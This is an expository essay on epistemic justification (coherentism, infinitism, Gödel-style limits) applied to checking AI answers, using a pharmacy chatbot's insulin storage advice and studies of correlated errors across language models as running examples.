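An inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose a mathematician is unsure whether a theory covered by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is consistent, and finds a proof of its consistency inside it. Such a proof exists with probability 0 if the theory is consistent and 1 if it isn't, so its likelihood ratio is 0. Unlike Roxanne's perfect record, which was only useless, this proof would show that the theory is inconsistent. Some weaker theories escape Gödel's theorem and prove their own consistency. Their proofs would exist whether or not the theories were consistent, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

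None of this is a reason to suspect arithmetic. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, using a form of induction that can't be justified within ordinary arithmetic. A determined skeptic can doubt that induction too. The same limit applies when people try to verify a proof-checking program in its own language.

### Accurate systems that people trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply arguments like Gödel's to AI. They consider systems that may either answer a question or abstain, and they define three properties:

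- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that an accurate system which somebody trusts can't have human-level reasoning.

The proof is easiest to follow for a system that always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. A short program asks the system whether the program itself will eventually stop. If the system answers "yes", the program runs for ever, and otherwise it stops at once. Both "yes" and "no" would therefore be false, so an accurate system has to abstain, and then the program stops. People who trust the system can prove that the program will stop, but the system can't give that answer.

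The system could safely state that if it is accurate, the program stops. It can't then assume its own accuracy and conclude that the program stops, a step much like the last one in Gödel's argument. Its users can draw that conclusion because they are a separate party, and so could a second AI system that trusted the first. In this simple case nobody needs to trust the system, since they can run the program and watch it stop. But the full proof uses a program that must stop on infinitely many inputs, which nobody could test one by one.

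Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network. They also consider a system whose stated probabilities need only be within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always finishes, it abstains every time on some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99. Training the system to handle that program doesn't solve the problem, because the improved system abstains on another such program.

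The definitions are far from ordinary use. An accurate system, as defined, never makes a mistake on any question, a standard that neither a chatbot nor a pharmacist meets. Trust is all or nothing and needn't have any grounds. If people trust an inaccurate system, their proof that the program stops has a false premise. A single contrived program about the system itself is enough to deny it human-level reasoning, even if it can solve every problem anyone would want solved. People have similar blind spots. Ann can't truthfully say "Ann will never say this sentence", though Ben can. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result concerns worst cases and say they aren't arguing that humans reason better than AI. The theorem gives the pharmacy no reason to distrust its chatbot about insulin.

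### A model that reviews its own answer

Suppose again that the chatbot learned the old storage time of 42 days, and the current leaflet says 28. The pharmacy's software prompts it to check its answer before sending it. The chatbot reconsiders the question, recalls 42 days again, and approves the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that methods of this kind measure a model's internal states, not whether its answers are true. If training has consistently taught a model an error, the model will repeat it each time it checks.

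Self-review provides a little more evidence than Roxanne's procedure, because a model sometimes rejects its own answers. How much evidence an approval provides depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, 40 are wrong because of a slip, such as a miscopied digit, and 60 are wrong because the model learned something false. Suppose also that its review approves 95 per cent of the right answers, 25 per cent of the slips and 95 per cent of the false beliefs, which the model can't distinguish from true ones.

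| Answers | Number | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Wrong through a slip | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong through a false belief | 60 | 57 | 3 |

A right answer is 3.8 times as likely to be approved as a slip (0.95 / 0.25), but only as likely to be approved as a false belief. Approval therefore helps distinguish right answers from slips, but not from false beliefs. About 93 per cent of the 922 approved answers are right, up from 90 per cent before the review, and 57 of the 67 remaining errors are false beliefs.

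The table also shows how self-correction can make a model worse. If the model replaces every answer it rejects, it spoils 45 right ones. Even if it fixes all 33 wrong ones, the number of right answers falls from 900 to 888. Liu and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which models' reasoning often got worse after they tried to correct it, and in which apparent improvements vanished when the researchers removed external feedback. Today's models may well be much better at catching slips, but that wouldn't change the last row as long as the review draws on the same memory as the answer. The pharmacy would do better to send the 78 rejected answers to a pharmacist, since 42 per cent of them are wrong.

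Asking the model for its confidence has the same weakness. In research that Liu and colleagues cite, ranges that models gave with 99 per cent confidence contained the true answer only 65 per cent of the time. In a new conversation, the model can't see its earlier reasoning, so it may no longer defend a slip, but it still has the same false belief about insulin. Training the model on the answers it approved would only reinforce that belief.

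The review really tests the 42-day figure once the model has to open the current leaflet and compare. The leaflet's figure is 28 days, which doesn't depend on what the model learned. The model could still misread it, perhaps as the 42 it learned, so the software should also copy out the sentence from the leaflet for a pharmacist to read.

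## Agreement among sources nobody has checked

The leaflet can correct the chatbot because its figure comes from a different source, but nobody at the pharmacy has checked the leaflet either. Suppose the insulin box, a medicines website and a pharmacist at another branch all give the same figure of 28 days. Most people would feel fairly sure of it, even if they couldn't vouch for any of the four sources. Coherentism is a theory of justification on which this kind of agreement can justify their confidence. It is an attractive answer to the regress because it lets unverified sources support one another, but that support is worth little if the sources would all make the same mistake.

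### Support through a whole system

Coherentists think that justification belongs primarily to whole systems of belief, so on their view the demand for a reason behind each reason does not arise. BonJour defended the best-known version of coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he held that a system is justified if it is coherent enough.

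Suppose the assistant believes that the insulin fridge is at 5 °C, that the display shows 5, that the motor comes on a few times an hour, and that a bottle of water on the bottom shelf is cold but not frozen. These beliefs fit together, and a frozen bottle would force the assistant to give one of them up. According to BonJour, a coherent system of beliefs must be consistent and shouldn't contain beliefs that it also makes improbable. Strong inferential links between beliefs add coherence, while unexplained anomalies and a split into unconnected parts reduce it. He didn't say how to weigh these factors against one another, and counting links favours large systems just because they are large.

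All of this concerns how well beliefs fit together, which is also true of the claims in a good novel. Olsson (2002) remarks in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a novel may be far more coherent than reality. Rival sets of beliefs can also be equally coherent. The assistant could believe instead that the fridge is at 9 °C, that the display reads four degrees low, and that a bottle at 9 °C feels cold to a warm hand. These beliefs fit together just as well, but if they are true, the insulin is too warm.

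BonJour tried to make justification depend on input from the world by adding what he called the Observation Requirement. We form some beliefs without inferring them, such as the assistant's belief, on opening the door and looking, that the bottle is frozen. A justified system of beliefs must include the belief that a reasonable variety of these "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs are highly reliable, so the assistant can't just ignore the frozen bottle. BonJour also took into account how long a system had stayed coherent.

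The Observation Requirement helps against the novel, but it reduces the role of coherence. Olsson suspects that the requirement provides all of the justification. If spontaneous beliefs have some credibility before anyone compares them, the theory is a mild foundationalism in which coherence strengthens support that already exists. If they have none, it is hard to see why adding more of them should bring the system closer to the truth.

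Susan Haack combines foundationalism and coherentism in a view she calls foundherentism. Her model is a crossword, in which the clues stand for experience and the completed entries for a person's other beliefs. A solver who is unsure of 4 across looks at its clue and the entries that cross it, and considers how secure those entries are apart from 4 across. Assessing them independently keeps the mutual support from being simply circular. The solver needs both clues and crossing entries, because many sets of words could fill the grid and many clues fit more than one word. The crossword seems a better picture of the assistant's thinking than a chain does. But somebody wrote the crossword's clues to fit a solution, and a sceptic would ask how we know that experience fits the world in a similar way.

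### Witnesses with poor memories

C. I. Lewis discussed witnesses who are individually not very trustworthy but independently tell the same detailed story. In 1946 he wrote that one must soon be convinced that their story is "practically certain" (quoted in McGrew 2015, *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism*). A small model shows how this can happen.

Somebody left the insulin fridge open overnight. Dana is one of ten people with keys, so the probability that Dana did it starts at 0.1. The owner separately asks five colleagues who don't have keys. Each of them remembers who left last with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the ten names at random. A colleague who guesses will therefore name Dana with probability *a* = 0.1.

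If Dana did it, a colleague can name Dana by remembering, with probability *r*, or by guessing, with probability (1 − *r*)*a*. If somebody else did it, a colleague can name Dana only by guessing. The likelihood ratio of one report that names Dana is therefore

(*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / ((1 − *r*)*a*)

Suppose *r* is also 0.1, so the colleagues guess nine times out of ten. The ratio is 0.19 / 0.09, or about 2.1. If the colleagues answer independently, each report that names Dana multiplies the odds, which start at 1 to 9, by about 2.1. If the others repeat the first colleague's answer, they would name Dana whether or not Dana did it, so each repetition has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

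| Colleagues who name Dana | Probability that Dana did it, if they answer independently | The same, if the others copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% |
| 3 | 51% | 19% |
| 4 | 69% | 19% |
| 5 | 82% | 19% |

Agreement among the five independent reports also raises the probability that any particular witness really remembered, from 10 per cent to about 43 per cent. So unverified sources can provide evidence of each other's reliability, and the owner doesn't need a sixth source to vouch for them.

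Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. Suppose a hundred people have keys, so that the starting probability and *a* are both 0.01. One report then makes it only 11 per cent probable that Dana did it, compared with 19 per cent when there were ten keys. But two independent reports make it 60 per cent probable, compared with 33, because two guessers would rarely pick the same name out of a hundred. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, adds that if a claim is improbable only because it is so specific, as with a winning lottery number, making the claim doesn't lower a witness's credibility. When an improbable claim does lower it, agreement with an independent witness can restore some of it.

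### Some credibility to begin with

If *r* is 0, the likelihood ratio is *a* / *a*, which is 1, so no number of agreeing reports changes the odds. People who only guess will sometimes agree on Dana, but they do so just as often when Dana is innocent as when Dana is guilty.

Lewis accepted this. He held that agreement can't make anything credible unless the separate reports have some credibility already. BonJour thought Lewis's own example showed the opposite, and that independent witnesses need no credibility at all beforehand. Huemer in 1997 and Olsson in 2002 argued that Lewis was right. Their argument takes "independent" to mean that once we settle whether Dana did it, one colleague's report makes no difference to the chance of another's. The proof is then short:

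1. If one report alone leaves the probability that Dana did it unchanged, that report is equally likely whether or not Dana did it. Its likelihood ratio is 1.
2. If the reports are independent, the ratio of two together is the product of their separate ratios.
3. That product is 1, so the two reports together also leave the probability unchanged.

Roche suggests that BonJour may have meant something weaker, that a report lacks credibility if it leaves its claim no more likely than not. A report that raised the probability of a claim from 10 to 50 per cent would fit that description, even though it is strong evidence. Nobody denies that several such reports together can be stronger evidence still. But if BonJour's spontaneous beliefs are like that, each of them already provides some evidence before anyone compares it with the others. According to a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*,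 granting this gives up a central motivation for coherentism.

McGrew thinks the witness models can't refute coherentism or support it, because they are foundationalist from the start. The owner in the model takes it for granted that five people said "Dana" and only asks what follows. A coherentist should also explain what justifies the owner's belief that they said it. This seems right about the dispute between the two schools, but the arithmetic still applies to anyone who has several sources and wants to know how much their agreement supports what they say.

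### More coherent but less probable

Even if coherence can't produce credibility from nothing, it might always help: if two sets of reports come from equally good, independent sources, the more coherent set might always be the more probable one. To test this, philosophers needed a measure of coherence, and they have proposed many. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Shogenji's divides the probability that all are true by what it would be if the claims were unrelated.

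Bovens and Hartmann, in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that no measure will do. They assume that the sources are partially reliable and independent, and that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. They compare sets of reports from equally reliable sources whose claims had the same chance of all being true beforehand. An invented example shows how the argument works. Take two sets of three claims, and suppose that before anybody reports them, the number of false claims in each set has these probabilities:

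| False claims | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One | 30% | 20% |
| Two | 10% | 70% |
| Three | 55% | 5% |

Suppose three sources each report one of the three claims in a set. If each source is ten times as likely to report its claim when the claim is true as when it is false, the chance that all three claims are true is 61 per cent for the first set and 65 per cent for the second. If each source is only twice as likely, the chances are 17 and 15 per cent, which puts the first set ahead. With good sources, the main risk is that exactly one claim is false, which is more likely in the first set. Poor sources also leave a serious risk that two claims are false, and that mostly affects the second set.

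A measure of coherence that ranks the first set higher is therefore wrong when the sources are good, and one that ranks the second set higher is wrong when they are poor. Ranking the sets as equally coherent doesn't help, since they would then have to be equally probable. The measure depends only on the content of the reports, so its ranking can't vary with the quality of the sources.

Olsson's 2005 theorem needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. In the fridge door example, when the witnesses remembered 10 per cent of the time, two reports naming Dana were more likely to be true with a hundred keyholders than with ten (60 per cent against 33). If they remember only 1 per cent of the time, the order reverses, to 4 per cent against 12. On Shogenji's measure, agreement on one name out of a hundred is more coherent than agreement on one out of ten, so with the worse witnesses the more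 coherent reports are less likely to be true. A measure with the opposite ranking has the same problem with the better witnesses. The only measures that avoid this problem give every case of complete agreement the same score, so they can't be used to compare such cases.

The theorems rule out a general law that more coherence means more probability, but they don't show that agreement is worthless. Every independent report in the fridge example raised the probability. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* also describes simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, higher coherence usually came with higher probability.

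Huemer (2011), in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, withdraws his earlier criticism of coherentism and rejects the assumptions behind the theorems. He argues that coherence can't depend on content alone, because one witness who says something twice provides the same content as two witnesses who each say it once. He also thinks that a fair comparison would give each single claim the same starting probability in both sets. This would exclude both examples above. In the table, the average claim starts at 28 per cent in the first set and 42 per cent in the second. The risk is that if we hold enough things equal, the more coherent set will be more probable by definition.

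Huemer's defence of independent witnesses without credibility is less convincing. He replaces the usual definition of independence with a weaker condition, that once the first witness has asserted something, the second is more likely to concur if it is true than if it is false. He also reinterprets what it means for a witness to lack credibility. On his account, it means that one witness's assertion leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness *doesn't* concur. Suppose two witnesses have had the chance to assert 100 true claims and 100 false ones:

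| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both assert it | 40 | 20 |
| Only the first asserts it | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second asserts it | 20 | 20 |
| Neither asserts it | 20 | 40 |

These figures satisfy his conditions. A claim that only one witness asserts is true half the time, the same as before either spoke, and a claim that both assert is true two times in three. But of the 100 claims that the first witness asserts, 60 are true. So the first witness's word is evidence before anyone asks the second, and it has the credibility that Lewis said was necessary. Other figures that met the conditions would have the same result, because the probability that a claim is true after only the first witness has spoken is an average of two values: a raised one, in case the second agrees, and an unchanged one, in case the second doesn't. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, though he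 no longer thinks that probability theory refutes it.

### Independence needs support too

The owner's 82 per cent depends on the five colleagues not having talked to each other. If there was a 1 per cent chance that they had met beforehand and would all repeat one person's answer, the probability that Dana did it falls to 21 per cent. This is because five people who mostly guess almost never agree by accident, so their agreement makes it about 97 per cent probable that they talked. Even if the chance that they would all copy was one in ten thousand, the probability that Dana did it would fall to 67 per cent.

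The possibility of copying weakens agreement less when the witnesses are better. If each colleague remembered half the time, the same 1 per cent chance of copying would leave the probability at 92 per cent. Olsson notes that slight influence between witnesses doesn't cancel the value of their agreement either. But agreement among very poor sources is impressive only if one can almost rule out a common origin, which requires evidence about the sources. The owner might know that the colleagues were on different shifts, but only by trusting whoever wrote the rota.

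The four sources that say 28 days fail this test. The manufacturer printed both the box and the leaflet, and the website and the pharmacist probably got the figure from one of them, much as several newspapers got the "Brazilian aardvark" from Wikipedia. Their agreement is good evidence that the manufacturer says 28 days, but it adds very little evidence that the insulin lasts that long.

Sources can also share errors without any contact. Suppose Dana is known for leaving doors open, so that a colleague who can't remember who left the door open says "Dana" 60 per cent of the time instead of 10. If five colleagues who never spoke to each other all named Dana, that would then raise the probability that Dana did it only to 21 per cent. This matters for AI models, which may all be prone to the same wrong answer.

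### How often AI models make the same mistake

The pharmacy could ask several chatbots from different companies the same question. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often such models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

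More recent results are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but counting votes couldn't identify which one. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, also found that confident errors recur across models from different companies more often than chance would explain.

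Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled, and counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. If *k* judges have an average correlation *φ* between their errors, the formula is

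effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering slightly reduced the nine judges' equivalent, to 1.94 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. They all agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of those, compared with about 0.02 per cent under independence. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 37 per cent of the remaining items. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates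 that panels of ten people are worth between 4 and 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task. That estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, which would hide any groups of people who tend to make the same errors.

Forecasts may be even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The typical correlation for people is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from other research. Some correlation is also inevitable, because a surprising event makes everybody's forecasts wrong.

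Choosing models from different families is the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models from five families, which judged whether the same claims were true. They compared the models' answers, and also used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then the share of false claims that both accept is

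*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two models that accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims would both accept 0.5 per cent of them if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors would raise this to about 2.5 per cent, and the maximum is 5. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly. At the same correlation, a more accurate second model would reduce both the overlap expected by chance and the overlap added by correlation, so accuracy seems a better reason to choose a model than who made it.

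The value of agreement also varied with the subject. On simple statements such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", less than 3 per cent of the statements that two models both accepted were false. On three harder sets of questions, Gorbett and colleagues put the figure for the models' answers at between 8 and 37 per cent, after correcting for a tendency to say yes.

Testing models in pairs isn't enough to show how often a larger group will fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In a quarter of cases all three are wrong, and in each of the other three quarters a different one is wrong alone. Any two of them look independent, since both are wrong a quarter of the time. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, while three independent models would do so only an eighth of the time.

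Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar excess in practice. Of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 companies all failed the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but also many small ones. The form of the question also mattered. Of 79 science questions, there were none that every model failed when given options to choose from, but 10 that every model failed when writing its own answer. Models that fail the same question don't always give the same answer, so disagreement could still have warned the user in some of these cases.

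The answer key may be wrong on some of the 17 problems, which would look exactly like a mistake shared by 67 models. The pharmacy would face the same difficulty if it tested how often its chatbots fail together on questions about medicines. It would have to mark their answers against some reference, probably the leaflets in its folder, and if a leaflet were out of date, several correct chatbots would appear to share an error.

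## Long chains of checks and when to stop

The pharmacy could check its leaflets against the manufacturer's records, the records against the laboratory's results, and those results against another laboratory's. Wherever it stopped, a sceptic could ask why it stopped there. Infinitists reply that the chain of reasons need never end. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* describes mostly neglect and hostile dismissal of this view until Peter Klein began to defend it in 1998.

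### Klein's endless reasons

Klein relies on two principles, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) set out in *The Regress Problem*. A claim must not appear among the reasons for itself, and for every reason a person has, a further reason must be available to them. The first rules out circular chains of reasons and the second rules out chains that end, so the chain must be endless.

Foundationalists reject the second principle. In *Infinitism*, Klein asks them what is special about the belief they stop at. If they say that it comes from perception, he asks whether that makes it more likely to be true. If they say no, or that they don't know, relying on the belief looks arbitrary. If they say yes, they have given a further reason and the series has continued. Klein invents a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who accepts any belief formed on a Wednesday. Nobody holds this view, because nobody has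 a reason to think that beliefs formed on Wednesdays are more likely to be true.

This resembles BonJour's argument against starting points, and Alston's reply that a person can be justified without being able to show it applies here too. Klein accepts that distinction but thinks it stops helping once someone has raised the question, because a person who can't answer should then become less confident. That seems right when an inspector questions the pharmacy, but it is less clear that the assistant needed an answer before anybody asked.

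Klein answers Aristotle's objection that nobody can get through an endless series of reasons by arguing that the reasons only need to be available. In his example, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg repeat, 366 + 71 = 437 is available to someone who has never thought about it but can do the sum. The person must still have given some of the reasons, and how many depends on the situation. The leaflet may satisfy a customer, while an inspector may also want to see the manufacturer's records. On Klein's account, a belief is never completely justified, but it can be justified well enough to count as knowledge.

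Arithmetic has an endless supply of sums, but an endless series of reasons for thinking that insulin keeps for 28 days is harder to find. A pharmacist could cite the leaflet, the laboratory, its instruments and the physics behind the instruments, but would probably run out of reasons after a dozen steps. Critics of infinitism also object that endless chains of reasons are hard to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one readily available endless chain, but a foundationalist offered it, and it is compatible with foundationalism.

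Endless chains can also be too easy to construct. A reason for any claim P is "Q, and if Q then P". A reason for that is "R, and if R then both Q and 'if Q then P'", and so on for ever. Replacing P with "not P" throughout gives an equally long chain for the denial of P, so an endless chain can't be enough to justify a claim. Klein answers that, except in paradoxical cases, the two chains won't both be available to the same person. His critics suspect that whatever makes one chain available and not the other could justify the claim without an endless chain.

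Jonathan Dancy objects that if all justification is conditional, nothing is ever simply justified. If A rests on B and C, for example, then A is justified only on condition that B and C are. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, compare the situation to taking a cheque to a bank teller who gives you another cheque for another teller, and so on, so that you never receive any gold.

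Klein replies that Dancy's objection assumes reasoning can only pass on justification that the reasons already have. He thinks finding a reason for a belief gives the belief a new kind of justification, which the reason itself may not have yet. An anonymous reviewer asked whether this works even if the reason came from an unreliable process and the person has no grounds for thinking it true. Klein says the belief still gains something, though not enough for knowledge. This is hard to accept because, in Cling's example, a person with no reason to believe they have ten million dollars infers that they have at least five million, and they seem no better off for it.

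### Lewis and Reichenbach on probability

C. I. Lewis turned the worry about conditional support into a calculation. He held that "If anything is to be probable, then something must be certain". The philosopher Hans Reichenbach disagreed and thought that all we have is "an elastic net of probability relations, floating in open space". They argued in letters and in print from 1930 until 1952.

In Atkinson and Peijnenburg's reconstruction of his argument, Lewis multiplied together the probabilities of each claim given the next. If each probability is 0.99, the product is about 37 per cent after 100 links and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. An endless chain would reduce the probability of any first claim to zero. Lewis concluded that the chain must end in something certain.

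His multiplication leaves out the cases in which the first claim is true although the second is false. A leaflet may give the right storage time even though the manufacturer's record is wrong, because a proofreader noticed the mistake. The correct formula, known as the rule of total probability, has two terms:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Bertrand Russell made the same mistake in a 1948 book. Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter, and Russell conceded it three weeks later. Lewis, however, doubted that the second term would help, and he challenged Reichenbach to prove that such a series could lead to anything but zero. Reichenbach died in 1953, apparently without having taken up the challenge. Atkinson and Peijnenburg later supplied the proof.

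### How the end point's influence fades

Suppose that a storage time passes from one document to the next, and that each person copies it from the document before. If the earlier document is right, the copy is right with probability α. If the earlier document is wrong, the copy is right with probability β, because someone may notice the error and correct it. Write *x*₀ for the probability that the customer's figure is right, *x*₁ for the probability that the document it came from is right, and so on back to the end point, *xₙ*. The rule of total probability gives

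*x*₀ = α*x*₁ + β(1 − *x*₁) = β + (α − β)*x*₁

There is one probability that a link leaves unchanged. Call it *x*\*. It satisfies *x*\* = β + (α − β)*x*\*, so

*x*\* = β / (1 − (α − β))

Subtracting the equation for *x*\* from the one for *x*₀ shows that *x*₀ − *x*\* = (α − β)(*x*₁ − *x*\*). Each link therefore multiplies the distance from *x*\* by α − β, and after *n* links

*x*₀ − *x*\* = (α − β)ⁿ(*xₙ* − *x*\*)

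If α is larger than β and the links are not perfect, α − β lies between 0 and 1. Its powers shrink towards zero, so *x*₀ tends to *x*\* whatever the end point is like. Lewis's answer of zero is correct only if β is zero, that is, if a copy of a wrong document is never right.

If α = 0.99 and β = 0.04, then α − β is 0.95 and the limit is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. Changing the end point from certainly wrong to certainly right raises the first probability by 0.95ⁿ.

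| Links | Probability that the customer's figure is right if the end point is certainly wrong | The same, if the end point is certainly right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.795 | 0.801 | 0.006 |

The chains people rely on are near the top of this table. The chain behind the pharmacy's chatbot had only three links, and with these values of α and β the difference would be 0.86. The end point keeps at least half of its full influence until the chain reaches 14 links, and people rarely make that many checks in a row. A pharmacy therefore can't excuse a bad guideline on the grounds that end points stop mattering in long enough chains.

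The table's third column also bears on Klein's claim that a belief becomes better justified as a person gives more reasons for it, because the probability there falls as the chain gets longer. Atkinson and Peijnenburg suggest that longer chains make the justification more reliable, in the sense that they bring the probability closer to its final value, which may be lower than its starting value.

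The links determine how quickly the influence of the end point fades. If α is 0.95 and β is 0.45, the difference it makes is only 0.06 after four links and 0.001 after ten. If α is 0.999 and β is 0.001, the difference is still 0.82 after a hundred links. With perfect links, where α is 1 and β is 0, the influence never fades. Atkinson and Peijnenburg also allow the links to differ from one another. In that case, the influence fades to nothing unless the links get closer to perfect so quickly along the chain that the shortfalls, 1 − (α − β), add up to a finite total.

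More careful copying therefore makes the end point matter for longer, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that fading will make a verification chain safer. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's example is a bacterium whose chance of having a trait depends on whether its mother had it. With the first values of α and β above, about 80 per cent of the bacteria will have the trait after many generations, whether or not the first one did. In the same way, a figure copied a hundred times has an 80 per cent chance of being right, almost regardless of whether the laboratory got it right. The proof refutes Lewis by showing that a claim can have a definite probability without an end point that is certain, but an owner who wants to know what the laboratory found would still prefer a short chain.

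### Support for the links

The calculation needs no end point, but somebody had to find out the values of α and β. For the copied storage time, this might mean comparing a few thousand copies with their originals. If α were really 0.97 instead of 0.99, the limit would fall from 0.80 to 0.57. After 50 links, this small error in α would change the result more than learning whether the end point was right or wrong.

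Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that such probabilities come from observation and experiment. In their view, this distinguishes the bacteria from a fairy tale in which the power to turn a prince into a frog passes from mother to daughter. If someone questions the value of α, it can have its own chain of support, and so can every probability in that chain. The result is a branching network, and they show that the influence of its end points still fades as it grows. They also stress that a conditional probability differs from a traditional foundation because it gives only what to expect if something else is true.

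*A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* accepts that infinitely many conditional probabilities could justify an unconditional one, and holds that this is consistent with foundationalism. That seems right, because the proof shows what follows from α and β but not what entitles anyone to rely on them, and many foundationalists would have stopped the regress at roughly "observation and experiment" anyway.

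In *Probabilistic regresses and the availability problem for infinitism*, Podlaskowski and Smith (2014) doubt, for a different reason, that the mathematics helps infinitists. Their example, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg discuss, is Carl, who is brilliant at calculating probabilities but can't understand some of the claims involved. Carl can work out the probability of the first claim in an endless chain, but he isn't justified in believing it because he doesn't grasp the reasons. Atkinson and Peijnenburg agree about Carl, and say that justification takes both reasons and some calculation, which a person can use to work out how many reasons are enough.

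For example, suppose α is 0.95 and β is 0.45, and a person has followed four links but has no idea whether the fifth claim is true. The first claim has a probability of 0.84 if the fifth is certainly false, and 0.91 if it is certainly true. Further links can only narrow this range. Someone who is satisfied with that range can stop there, even if the next reason is far from obvious. Klein let context decide how many reasons are enough, and this calculation makes his answer more precise, at least for people who know α and β.

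### Whether to add another check

The pharmacy also has to consider what a check costs. Suppose that an answer is wrong with probability *p*, that a check catches a wrong answer with probability *d*, that each wrong answer which gets through costs the pharmacy an amount *L*, and that the check costs *c*. Assume for now that it raises no false alarms and that the pharmacy corrects every error it catches. The check then saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so it is worth having if

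*pdL* > *c*

Let *p* be 0.1, *d* 0.8, *L* £1,000 and *c* £5. The first check saves an average of £80 per answer and leaves 2 per cent of answers wrong. A second check that catches 80 per cent of those errors saves another £16 and leaves 0.4 per cent wrong. A third would save £3.20, which is less than it costs, so the pharmacy should stop after two.

| Checks | Answers still wrong | Average loss per answer | Cost of checking | Total |
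|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| 1 | 2% | £20 | £5 | £25 |
| 2 | 0.4% | £4 | £10 | £14 |
| 3 | 0.08% | £0.80 | £15 | £15.80 |

Because each check saves only a fifth as much as the one before, much higher stakes justify only a few more checks. If a wrong answer cost £100,000 instead of £1,000, the pharmacy should pay for five checks.

An owner who stops for this reason expects about 4 answers in 1,000 to be wrong and has decided that finding them isn't worth the extra checking. The owner doesn't have to think that the last check is infallible, or claim Wright's kind of entitlement to ignore the risk. A sceptic could accept all of this, since it is a reason to stop checking and not a reason to believe any particular answer.

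Most real checks do raise false alarms. The pharmacy's AI judge rejected 5 per cent of the correct answers in its test. Suppose that each false alarm costs £250, perhaps because customers who get no answer throw away good insulin. A second check with the same rate of false alarms would then cost about £17 per answer, made up of £5 for the check itself and about £12 for false alarms. That is more than the £16 it saves, so the pharmacy should now stop after one check.

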